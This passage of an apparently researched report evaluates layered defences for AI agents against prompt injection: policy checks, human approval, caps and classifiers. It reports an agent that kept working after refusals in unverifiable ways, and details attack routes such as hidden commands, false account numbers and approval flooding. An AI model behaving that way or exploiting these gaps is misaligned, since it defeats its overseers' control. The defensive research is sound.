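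Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and sells the product that came out best, although it did not have the scenarios beforehand. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to all the models in the table, but they weren't tailored to any of them, so an attacker who spent weeks on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

The comparison between the two companies is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the public competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model tended to work on the others too, so attacks optimised on one Claude model could be unusually effective against GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers connected every agent to the browser through the same simple software, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where those protections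 might have helped. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but at 95% confidence, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. This estimate treats the sample as 72 scenarios rather than 720 attempts, which is safer because the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to turn out alike.

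Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, said the day after Anthropic's post that he wanted more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about malicious instructions that look like an ordinary project setup step, which resembles the mistake Nguyen and colleagues observed in GPT-5. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for his attack on Opus 5 in auto mode.

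Rehberger's claim concerns a single attack designed for this target, so it doesn't contradict the zero in the table. It suggests that the zero applies to the scenarios tested and not to auto mode in general. The larger independent tests, INFUSE and AgentCanary, covered earlier models such as GPT-5.4, so they don't establish how well Opus 5 resists a determined attacker.

### What the safeguards can contribute

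An agent that resists most injections proposes fewer bad actions. If 1,000 hostile e-mails reach the accounts assistant in a year and it follows the instructions in 20% of them, the company's other controls have to stop 200 attempts. At 2%, they have to stop 20. This leaves fewer chances for a gap in the policy or a tired reviewer to let a payment through. Aljumaily and colleagues describe prompt safeguards as "noise reduction" because they reduce the number of attempts without changing the worst a successful attack can do.

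Fewer attempts also mean fewer alerts, but how many fewer depends on what triggers them. Alerts from a policy check that blocks only wrong actions fall almost in proportion to the attempts. But when dangerous actions are rare, most of the auto mode classifier's alerts are false alarms, and the number of false alarms hardly changes.

These safeguards matter most where no rule can evaluate the content. For example, a supplier's offer might contain hidden text instructing the assistant to recommend that supplier. A policy check has nothing to block, so the clerk gets a fair comparison of the offers only if the model ignores the hidden text or a detector catches it.

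The safeguards offer much less protection against false information. If an e-mail merely states that Northmill's new account ends in 4471, it contains no command for the model to ignore. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly might enter the number in the supplier's record, because the clerk had asked it to deal with the e-mail.

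## Combining policy checks, human approval and prompt safeguards

Prompt safeguards can't stop an e-mail that only states a false account number, so the company has to combine them with controls that can.

### One action through four controls

Suppose three dishonest messages reach the accounts assistant in one week:

| Message | Prompt safeguards | Policy check | Person | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
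| Hidden command to mail out the supplier list | The model usually ignores it | Blocks the e-mail if the model obeys | Receives no request | The log records the attempt |
| False new account number for Northmill | No effect | Holds the change until a person decides | Phones Northmill | No payment can exceed €4,800 |
| Invoice inflated by €200 | No effect | Allows the payment | Receives no request unless the invoice and the order differ | Staff can trace the payment and claim the money back |

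Each control should be able to stop an action, but not to release one that another control has stopped. If both the policy and the reviewer must allow a call, either can stop it. If approval can override a policy block, permission from either is enough for a call to run, and a tired reviewer may release the e-mail with the supplier list. A person should therefore decide only the calls for which the policy returns ASK.

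The policy check should come before human approval, so that people receive requests only for actions the policy allows. The order of the controls wouldn't affect which actions run if every control could only stop actions and always gave the same result for the same action, but people don't always decide the same way.

Claude Code's auto mode also applies the user's rules first, but it ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. Otherwise a rule that permits every Python command would let the agent skip the classifier by putting a dangerous command in a Python script.

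### Thirteen tasks on two real models

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared prompt safeguards, policy checks and the two combined on 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools. Five read material such as e-mails, files and web pages, and seven took actions such as sending mail, deleting a file, running a shell command or changing an industrial device's settings. The agent ran on one of two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B or the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each defence on 156 attacks per model (12 per task) and 78 harmless runs.

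A program independent of the defences judged each attack by its effects. To check how well the program recognised the attacker's call, two of the researchers labelled 200 attack runs by hand. Each agreed with the program on at least 96% of them.

In the table, the figure for the smaller model comes first:

| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
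|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and marked text | 47% / 42% | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Marked text and detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% / 81% | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% / 81% | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
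| Task-bound permissions | 64% / 84% | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, marked text and detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

With task-bound permissions, the models still proposed the attacker's call in most attacks, but few of those calls ran. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) also counts the model's compliance separately from the agent's execution, and reports one setup in which the model complied every time but no attack took effect. Counting only the model's answers would make that setup look completely insecure.

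Simple and hardened checks did about equally well in this test. The hardened checks had earlier let through far fewer of the 33 attack variants, but the models here didn't vary how they wrote the arguments.

In the measurements, a policy check did not always stop more attacks than prompt safeguards. With the larger model, marked text and a detector stopped every attack, while task-bound permissions let 7.7% through. But the attacks had fixed wordings, and none of them targeted the detector.

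The researchers used the measured rates to calculate an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten attempts with the most effective wording for each defence. Against a warning in the prompt, the chance would be 91% with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. Adding marked text would lower it to 84% and 60%, and using marked text with a detector would lower it to 38% and 0%. Against task-bound permissions, it would be about 8% for both models.

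The combination in the last row stopped all 312 attacks. But the attacks covered only 13 tasks, so up to about a fifth of similar tasks could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and the strictest policy again used their own list of authorised actions. They did not test any frontier models.

### Review in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues did not test human reviewers. All their results on human approval and taint tracking come from a simulation, in which a reviewer catches a dangerous request with probability

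h = 0.9 · max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) · 0.93ᵏ.

L is the average number of requests per harmless task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With L = 0.57, the reviewer catches 75% of dangerous requests at first and 36% after ten. The simulation also assumes that taint tracking works in 95% of attacks and that reviewers wrongly reject 2% of harmless requests.

The researchers rated harm by tool, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data, and called an action severe from 8 upwards. The hardest test assumed a fully compromised model, which obeys every hidden instruction and tries every variant:

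| Arrangement | Average harm (0–10) | Attacks with a severe action | Requests per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text and detector | 10.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Human review without a policy check | 10.00 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Tool list and human review | 5.92 | 54% | 0.57 |
| Hardened checks and human review | 1.70 | 2% | 0.56 |
| Task-bound permissions alone | 0.69 | 0% | 0 |
| The same, with review of severe actions only | 0.69 | 0% | 0.31 |
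| The same, with review of severe actions and of actions after untrusted input | 0.26 | 0% | 0.57 |

Prompt safeguards achieve nothing in this table because the researchers assumed a model that ignores them.

Reviewing only severe actions added no protection beyond task-bound permissions, since the policy had already blocked every unauthorised severe action. The remaining harm came from permitted actions with false content, such as a report with a wrong reading. Reviewing actions that followed untrusted input, including low-severity ones such as writing a file, covered these cases and cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. Without review of the low-severity actions, average harm went back to 0.69.

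Raising the severity threshold from 8 to 10 for reviewing actions without untrusted input cut approval requests from 0.56 to 0.38 per harmless task, while harm stayed about the same (0.21 and 0.19). The same settings gave slightly different values in different runs, so the small difference in harm is weak evidence that the higher threshold is safer.

The improvement to 0.26 may be overstated, because the simulated reviewer recognises a false report as easily as a forbidden command. A real reviewer who doesn't know the correct pressure reading can't tell that the report is false.

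A separate test of the smaller model led the researchers to reject their assumption that a model becomes steadily more likely to obey as an attack gets stronger. One wording succeeded 50% of the time and a supposedly stronger one only 4%. A warning in the prompt made no detectable difference in that test (18 of 144 attempts succeeded with it and 20 without). When the researchers put the measured rates into the simulation, the results for the policy checks barely changed, because those checks don't depend on how the model responds to a wording.

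### Repeated requests and caps

Review without a policy check failed in the simulation because the attacker could keep asking. If a reviewer catches each dangerous request with probability c, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − cⁿ.

| Dangerous requests | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 86% |
| 2 | 19% | 98% |
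| 25 | 93% | almost 100% |

To keep the risk below 5% over 25 requests, the reviewer would have to catch 99.8% of them. Training is unlikely to achieve that, so the system has to limit the number of requests. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, however, a single request succeeds 86% of the time. A limit therefore helps only if the reviewer already catches most dangerous requests.

In practice the decisions aren't independent. A clerk who has phoned Northmill and learned that it doesn't own the account ending 4471 will refuse every later request to pay that account. But approval fatigue can make later requests more likely to succeed.

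Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a cap on requests that automatically refuses any beyond the limit. Without a policy check, 17% of attacks resulted in a severe action with a cap of one request, 37% with two, 73% with four and 98% with eight. With task-bound permissions and review after untrusted input, a cap of one reduced harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and the share of harmless tasks completed from 96.9% to 96.4%.

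Kodathala and colleagues tested a broader set of limits, also with a simulated reviewer. Their system limits how quickly an agent can request approval, shows the reviewer one request at a time, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after repeated refusals. Flooding the reviewer with requests succeeded every time without these limits and about half the time with them. They could measure flooding in seven agent frameworks, and none of the seven limited it within a single run.

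The right cap on approval requests depends on how often ordinary work needs approval. On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, Kodathala and colleagues' system requested approval 0.75 times per task on average, but 1.6 times in the busiest group. A cap of one request per task would therefore interrupt some legitimate work in that group.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, offer a way to measure this cost. For n tasks and a cap of k requests per task, they calculate

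TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k requests) / n.

A company could plot this for its own work and set the cap where raising it further would allow few additional tasks. The measure assumes that a person approves every request in a harmless task, so it shows how many harmless tasks a cap would block but not how much the cap would improve security.

A cap on each session is easy to evade if an agent can open new sessions or start sub-agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) therefore ties the agent's budget for extra access to its owner's credentials, and all sub-agents share it. The budget refills over time, and each new request costs more if there were others recently. The cost of a request at time t is multiplied by

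1 + λ Σⱼ 2^(−(t − tⱼ)/T),

where tⱼ are the times of earlier requests, including refused ones, λ sets how quickly the cost rises, and T is the half-life of the effect. With λ = 1, a request costs four times as much immediately after three others, but only 2.5 times as much one half-life later. In this design, a request that the budget can't cover may go to the owner, so the owner still needs a fixed limit on questions.

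Reviewers' workloads need limits too, because one person may review the work of many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

Sending reviewers fewer harmless requests also makes it harder, though not impossible, for an attacker to flood them. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attacker succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time under both policies.

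A cap gives attackers a new way to obstruct work. If hostile text makes the accounts assistant use up its requests, an honest supplier's payment may have to wait. The system should therefore alert the assistant's owner when the cap is reached, and keep pending payments on hold rather than let them fail.

### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

Advice on defence in depth often assumes that layers fail independently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, calls for "multiple independent controls at different layers". If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks, independence gives an overall miss rate of

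m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ,

and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that this calculation needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently. As with two human approvers, controls that fail on the same attacks protect little better than one.

With Qwen2.5-7B, all 12 attacks that passed the task-bound permissions (7.7%) came from the same task, the false pressure report, and every attack on that task succeeded. The 7.7% is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance that any given attack succeeds. If each attack had an independent 7.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 55% of the time. Instead, repeating these attacks on the other twelve tasks would probably achieve nothing, while an attacker who picks the pressure report needs only one attempt.

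For the same reason, adding a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests wouldn't necessarily reduce the rate from 7.7% to 0.77%. The rate stays at 7.7% if the reviewer can't check the pressure, but may fall to almost zero if they can.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often automated checks fail together. The test contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a system should block. One check consisted of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. Yang compared observed joint misses with the number that multiplication would predict:

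| Pair | Each misses alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual rates. The rules and the model are worth about 2.1 layers, while the two models are worth only about 1.3. A model from a different company did not help noticeably. Companies that run a second language model to check the first may therefore get much less extra protection than they expect.

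This is good evidence against multiplying the error rates of two language models, but weaker evidence that rules and models fail independently. Yang's statistical tests could not establish independence, and on a set of risky commands from another research team, rules and models shared more of their misses. Also, no attacker adapted to the checks, but someone who knows the rules could write an action that avoids them and then look for a wording that also gets past the model.

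An independent check can also be a poor one. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combination with three models caught nothing new. The models already blocked almost every action that the new rules caught.

Yang also found that results depend on how researchers count actions that a check sends to a person. One model seemed to miss only 1.4% of dangerous actions, but it had sent another 8.4% to a human reviewer. If none of those count as stopped, the miss rate is 9.8%. It is about 8.7% if reviewers catch them at Anthropic's measured rate, and about 2.3% if they catch 90%. The choice of counting method reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

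### A combined calculation

A more useful calculation follows each kind of attack through the controls that can affect it. Let N be the number of hostile messages and q the share that lead to a dangerous proposal. Let s be the share of those proposals that the policy cannot judge and holds for review. The policy misses a share d of the others, and the reviewer catches a share c of the requests. The expected number of harmful actions is

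N q [(1 − s)d + s(1 − c)].

Suppose again that the accounts assistant acts on 2% of 1,000 hostile messages a year, giving 20 dangerous proposals. Assume also that the policy cannot judge 10% of the proposals, misses 1% of the rest, and that each dangerous proposal reaches the reviewer at most once. These values are for illustration, apart from the measured 13.6%:

| Controls | Harmful actions if the reviewer catches 13.6% | Harmful actions if the reviewer catches 90% |
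|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Policy check alone, which lets doubtful actions through | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Policy check and reviewer | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers adds almost no protection beyond the policy check, while one who catches 90% of harmful requests removes more than four-fifths of the harm that the policy check misses. The more attentive reviewer working alone seems to do about as well as the policy check alone, but would also have to read every harmless request, and a hijacked agent could keep asking for approval.

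Prompt safeguards lower q, which changes every figure in the table by the same factor.

Containment limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. If all harmful actions were payments, a limit of €4,800 would cap the average yearly loss at about €9,200 with the inattentive reviewer and €1,800 with the attentive one.

The result is most sensitive to s, the share of attacks that the policy can't judge. The table assumes that s is 10%, but it is close to 100% for attacks that state a false account number in an ordinary e-mail, so protection against them depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

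### Costs and dependent layers

Extra controls can reduce how much work an agent completes. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding marked text and a detector to task-bound permissions lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 71% to 44%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same addition did not lower it, so a company would need to measure the effect on its own model.

Task-bound permissions helped the smaller model. Without a policy check, it mistakenly took unauthorised actions in 40% of harmless runs. Blocking those actions raised completion from 50% to 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 35).

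Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much strict policies limit an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo, such policies can lower task completion by up to 30%, but the tests don't let the protected agent ask a human for approval. The unprotected agent acts freely, although in real use somebody would have to approve many of its actions. When they counted approvals, a policy based on taint tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. An agent that also knew the policy and took it into account when planning reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9.

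Part of this reduction can come from letting a person declare a whole document trustworthy. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an e-mail lists ten tasks, and approving the e-mail once replaces ten separate approvals. But if one of those tasks is to change Northmill's account number, a single careless click approves that too. This kind of approval therefore suits a colleague's task list better than a supplier's e-mail.

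Controls can also come to depend on one another. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of hardened argument checks with human review, raising the threshold for reviewing severe actions from 8 to 10 reduced review work. This was safe while taint tracking worked, because reviewers still received risky actions that followed untrusted input. But the lower threshold had also served as a backup for taint tracking. When taint tracking failed completely, severe actions occurred in 7.7% of attacks at the higher threshold, compared with 1.7% at the lower one.

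With task-bound permissions, the same failure was much less serious. Average harm rose to 0.69, the same as with the policy alone, and no severe action got through.

Review can partly make up for an incomplete policy. It halved average harm from 1.62 to 0.80 when each policy rule had an 80% chance of being present, and lowered it from 3.21 to 2.17 when the chance was 60%. When there were no rules, average harm was 10 with or without review.

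A safeguard can obstruct recovery. Willison describes test runs in which auto mode let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Staff therefore need a way to suspend an agent and its programs without the automated reviewer's permission.

### Replacing routine approvals with automated review

Anthropic uses its tester study to argue for replacing most approvals in Claude Code. In that study, having people check every command as a second safeguard would have stopped only another 0.6% of the dangerous commands and would have meant constant interruptions. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt.

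The company also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This figure may overstate the benefit, because developers who already produce more code may be more likely to switch to auto mode.

Approvals that people click through can give a false impression of control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are only a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy states. An organisation that removes such approvals loses little protection, and its records then show more accurately who makes the decisions.

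Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated reviewers of 23 dangerous requests. The models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the exact action. When shown the exact action, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text; without those cases, the rate was about 2%. The sample is small, but replacing a person with a model that reads only the agent's own account would be a mistake.

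The main argument for keeping human approval is that automated review still sometimes fails. Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would have passed it. Yang's results suggest that a second language model would catch fewer of these commands than its own error rate implies. A person's errors may be less correlated with a model's, although the tester study gave no evidence of this.

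People can also obtain information that isn't in the system, for example by phoning Northmill. This is a strong reason to keep human approval for new accounts, but a weak one for requiring it for every shell command.

Developers already seem to place approval selectively. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of instructions for agents that work in repeated cycles and reports that 36% of the instructions include human approval, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions and changes to live systems. It recommends asking for approval at the irreversible step instead of at routine ones. In the accounts department, that rule would again have to cover the change of bank details as well as the payment.

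The evidence supports replacing routine approvals in coding if fixed rules and a sandbox limit the damage a harmful command can do when it goes undetected. For payments, it supports a narrower change. The company could let the policy check release payments within the limit to accounts already on file, and use automated review to flag unusual invoices. A person would still confirm every new account number by phone. If ten suppliers changed banks in a month, that person would make ten calls, regardless of how many invoices the assistant processed.

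## What studies with security practitioners would have to show

Most accounts departments could manage ten phone calls a month, but an organisation with hundreds of agents may need more decisions than its staff can make. Two US officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, while the department restricts their privileges and monitors them continuously.

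The two positions may be closer than they sound. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve every action, and Rojas objected only to human involvement at every step. Having a person confirm new account numbers while software handles the rest might satisfy both, if the person notices a false number. MeriTalk reports no measurements from either official.

### What security teams worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The interviewees came from 17 organisations and were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average.

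Most participants valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. SOC staff usually complain about false alarms, but with language models they worried more about missed attacks, because colleagues might accept a model's answer and stop checking. They blamed human habits and their own organisations' lack of preparation more than the models. Many were still willing to adopt the technology, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives.

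These are the opinions of people who responded to an invitation to discuss language models in SOCs. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest participants were judging much older models. The participants' worry about missed attacks is a good reason to measure over-reliance, but the interviews can't show how common over-reliance is.

### What developers say about approving actions

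Software developers have more experience with approval gates than most other workers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the generated code.

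Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. A study that counts every refusal as a stopped attack could therefore miss harm done another way.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users of agents may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so this difference doesn't mean that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

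Wu and colleagues kept only 124 of the 492 submissions they received through social media and referrals. They rejected 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and one excluded response contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Researchers who recruit practitioners online for a small payment now have to check that a person is answering.

Even honest answers describe only what people intend to do. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes in its appendix how 205 users were asked about sharing data with agents through written scenarios. Scenarios are an easy way to learn which requests people consider acceptable. But respondents have no real task to finish, such as an invoice, so they lose nothing by imagining that they would decide carefully.

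### What people did under observation

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people's intentions with their behaviour. The study covered 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour contest in which teams solved security puzzles, and analysed 2,299 chat messages with an AI assistant. Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand a suggested command before running it, and 41% expected to reject some suggestions. During the contest, they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. Participants sent back the result a median of 23 seconds after a suggestion.

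Participants had also planned to work with the assistant step by step, but they most often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution.

A contest rewards speed, and a bad command there does little harm. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how a hospital's security staff would behave. The difference between what participants planned to do and what they did matters more, because it suggests that an organisation can't find out how its reviewers work by asking them.

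An autonomous agent with no human partner scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held the human teams back. These results are evidence only about solving puzzles, because the contest gave no points for preventing a harmful action.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 14 months in a university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built an assistant that gathered evidence about security alerts and drafted reports. It could read tickets, logs and device records but couldn't change anything. During the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use it. The researchers examined 108 tickets from six analysts, but three of the analysts handled 100 of those tickets.

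At first, the analysts used the assistant for only three tickets in more than four weeks, because it presented what it had looked up as text that they would have had to verify. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where the assistant had found its information. Over the last four weeks of measurement, analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant.

The analysts used at least part of the assistant's draft in 98 of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 72. In 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended. They seem to have accepted its evidence but made their own decisions. This is encouraging for an approval gate where software collects the facts and a person judges them.

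Nobody independently checked whether those decisions were right. The analysts closed as harmless 26 tickets that the assistant had called uncertain, and 15 of these came from one pattern that students' own devices often produce. The analysts were probably right, but an attacker using the same technique could have looked just as ordinary. The researchers also built the tool they studied, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

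### Four claims to test separately

A combination of policy checks, human approval and prompt safeguards could succeed in one respect and fail in another, so a study has to separate four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The design stops more harm. | Fewer severe attacks take effect than with a simpler design. | It stops a fixed set of known attacks. |
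| People can operate it. | Reviewers refuse dangerous requests and accept honest ones. | Reviewers feel confident. |
| The work still gets done. | Staff finish as many tasks correctly, including those they do by hand. | The agent saves time on tasks that people chose to give it. |
| The benefit lasts. | The difference remains after several months. | Results are good in the first weeks. |

The existing studies leave large gaps. Banstola and colleagues observed real work for months but ran no simulated attacks and had no comparison group. The study of 1,053 testers measured catch rates in single sessions of artificial tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues compared combinations of controls but had to assume how human reviewers would behave. NIST's planned laboratory demonstrations can show whether the components work together, but not how staff will use them after six months.

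Approval also receives little research for something so common. Only five of the 59 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed dealt with it.

### Mapping the work and rating the harm

Researchers would begin by finding out how the work is done, and Thurner and colleagues' interviews offer a useful method. Each participant listed possible uses of a language model, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew a flowchart of one workflow, marking the model's steps. The interviewer asked what information entered and left those steps. Participants then argued against their own design. They also rated the likelihood and impact of five risks, including over-reliance and leaked data. Thurner and colleagues had left out attack techniques such as prompt injection, but participants kept raising them, so a study of agents should include them from the start.

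In the accounts department, the flowchart would show where account numbers enter, who may change them and where staff keep suppliers' phone numbers. It should also show legitimate exceptions, such as a supplier that changes banks or splits an invoice into two payments, because a policy that leaves these out will block real work. Staff input is still necessary when a model writes the rules. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically written rules covered only about 71% of what was necessary.

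The researchers should then measure ordinary work for a month before changing anything. Banstola and colleagues couldn't do this, because the SOC didn't record when analysts started a ticket by hand. They estimated that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but relied partly on the analysts' guesses about how long manual work took.

Next, several practitioners should independently rate how serious each possible outcome is, discuss their differences and settle the scale before the study begins. Aljumaily and colleagues rated harm by tool, so a false pressure report scored only 3, the same as any other written file. An engineer who might open a valve because of that report would probably rate it much higher.

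If sᵢ is the severity of attack i, and xᵢ is 1 if it takes effect and 0 if something stops it, the average harm over N attacks is

H = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_N x_N) / N.

Suppose two designs each let through 10 of 100 attacks, so both have an attack success rate of 10%. With one design, the ten attacks change delivery dates, which staff rated 2, so H is 0.2. With the other, they send money to a criminal, which staff rated 9, so H is 0.9. Because H is an average, nine wrong delivery dates raise it as much as two stolen payments, though they may not be as bad. The researchers should therefore also report the number of severe attacks that succeeded.

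The people who judge whether an attack took effect shouldn't know which design was in use. When Aljumaily and colleagues checked their own scoring, a second rater worked from shuffled records with the name of the defence removed. The two raters agreed on 96% of cases and disagreed mostly about reworded or half-finished attacks, so a field study should decide beforehand how to count those.

### Four groups and planted attacks

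The study could compare four groups, each with all the controls of the group before it and at least one more:

| Group | Controls on the assistant |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt safeguards only |
| 2 | Policy checks as well. Staff do by hand whatever the policy can't judge. |
| 3 | Targeted approval as well. The assistant proposes those actions and a person decides. |
| 4 | All layers, including spending limits, isolation and a cap on approval requests |

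The comparison between groups 2 and 3 is the most important test of human approval, because a company without an approval gate would probably leave changes to bank details to the clerk. It wouldn't let its assistant make them freely. If as many false account numbers get into the records in group 3 as in group 2, approval has saved some typing but hasn't improved security.

Researchers should assign whole teams to groups at random, because colleagues share one set of policies and talk to each other. If teams chose their own groups, the most careful ones might choose the most controls. All groups should use the same model, and the researchers should record every update to it.

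Every group has prompt safeguards, so this comparison can't show whether those safeguards help. The researchers could find out by switching the detector off for a random half of the planted messages.

The studies would need to plant three kinds of attack. The first is a message with a hidden command, which tests whether the model follows it. The second is a message that merely states a false account number, which tests whether anyone verifies it. The third is a dangerous tool call that the researchers insert after the model's step in the workflow, as if an attacker had already hijacked the model.

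The third kind, inserted calls, is necessary because recent models ignore most hidden commands. If severe attacks succeeded 2% of the time in one group and 1% in another, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Inserted calls test the policy and the reviewer without waiting for the model to fail. They aren't useful in group 1, which has nothing after the model that could stop them.

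These attacks must not do real damage. Anthropic avoided it in its tester study by changing only the text on the screen. In the accounts department, the researchers could invent a supplier with a plausible payment history and a phone number that they answer themselves. A reviewer who calls to check would hear that the supplier hasn't changed banks. A hidden backstop would block any payment to the planted account and record that it would have gone through. It should also block obviously dangerous real actions in every group, since the participants in group 1 would otherwise face a risk that the researchers had created.

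Planted requests should also be rare, because reviewers who see attacks as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did would probably catch a larger share of them than they do in ordinary work. A reviewer who handles 20 requests a day sees about 2,500 in six months, so 24 planted ones would make up about 1%.

The study should last at least six months. Researchers who studied Banstola and colleagues' assistant for only one month would have concluded that analysts didn't want it. A short study could also produce overly favorable results, because reviewers may start carefully and then lose interest, as a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had. The researchers could make months four to six the main comparison and report the first month separately.

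### What to record

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-weighted success | Average severity of planted attacks, counting stopped ones as zero | Depends on the severity scale |
| Catch rate | Share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse | Rises if they refuse everything |
| Wrongful rejections | Share of honest requests that reviewers refuse | Misses requests that they leave unanswered |
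| Decision time | Time from seeing a request to answering it | Includes lunch breaks and other work |
| Workarounds | Ways in which people or the agent avoid a control | People may hide them |
| Completed tasks | Share of tasks finished correctly and on time | Looks good if staff give the agent only easy tasks |

Studies would have to report the catch rate together with the rate of wrongful rejections, because a high catch rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are using judgement. A reviewer who rejects three in ten requests at random, without reading them, will catch about 30% of the dangerous ones, more than twice the rate of Anthropic's testers, but will also reject about 30% of the legitimate ones.

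A short decision time isn't always a bad sign. Refusing a payment to an unknown account may take five seconds, while approving a legitimate change of bank may require a ten-minute call. The median is also more useful than the average. In Banstola and colleagues' SOC, tickets took from 2.2 minutes to about five days to close, mainly because analysts left some open while they did other things.

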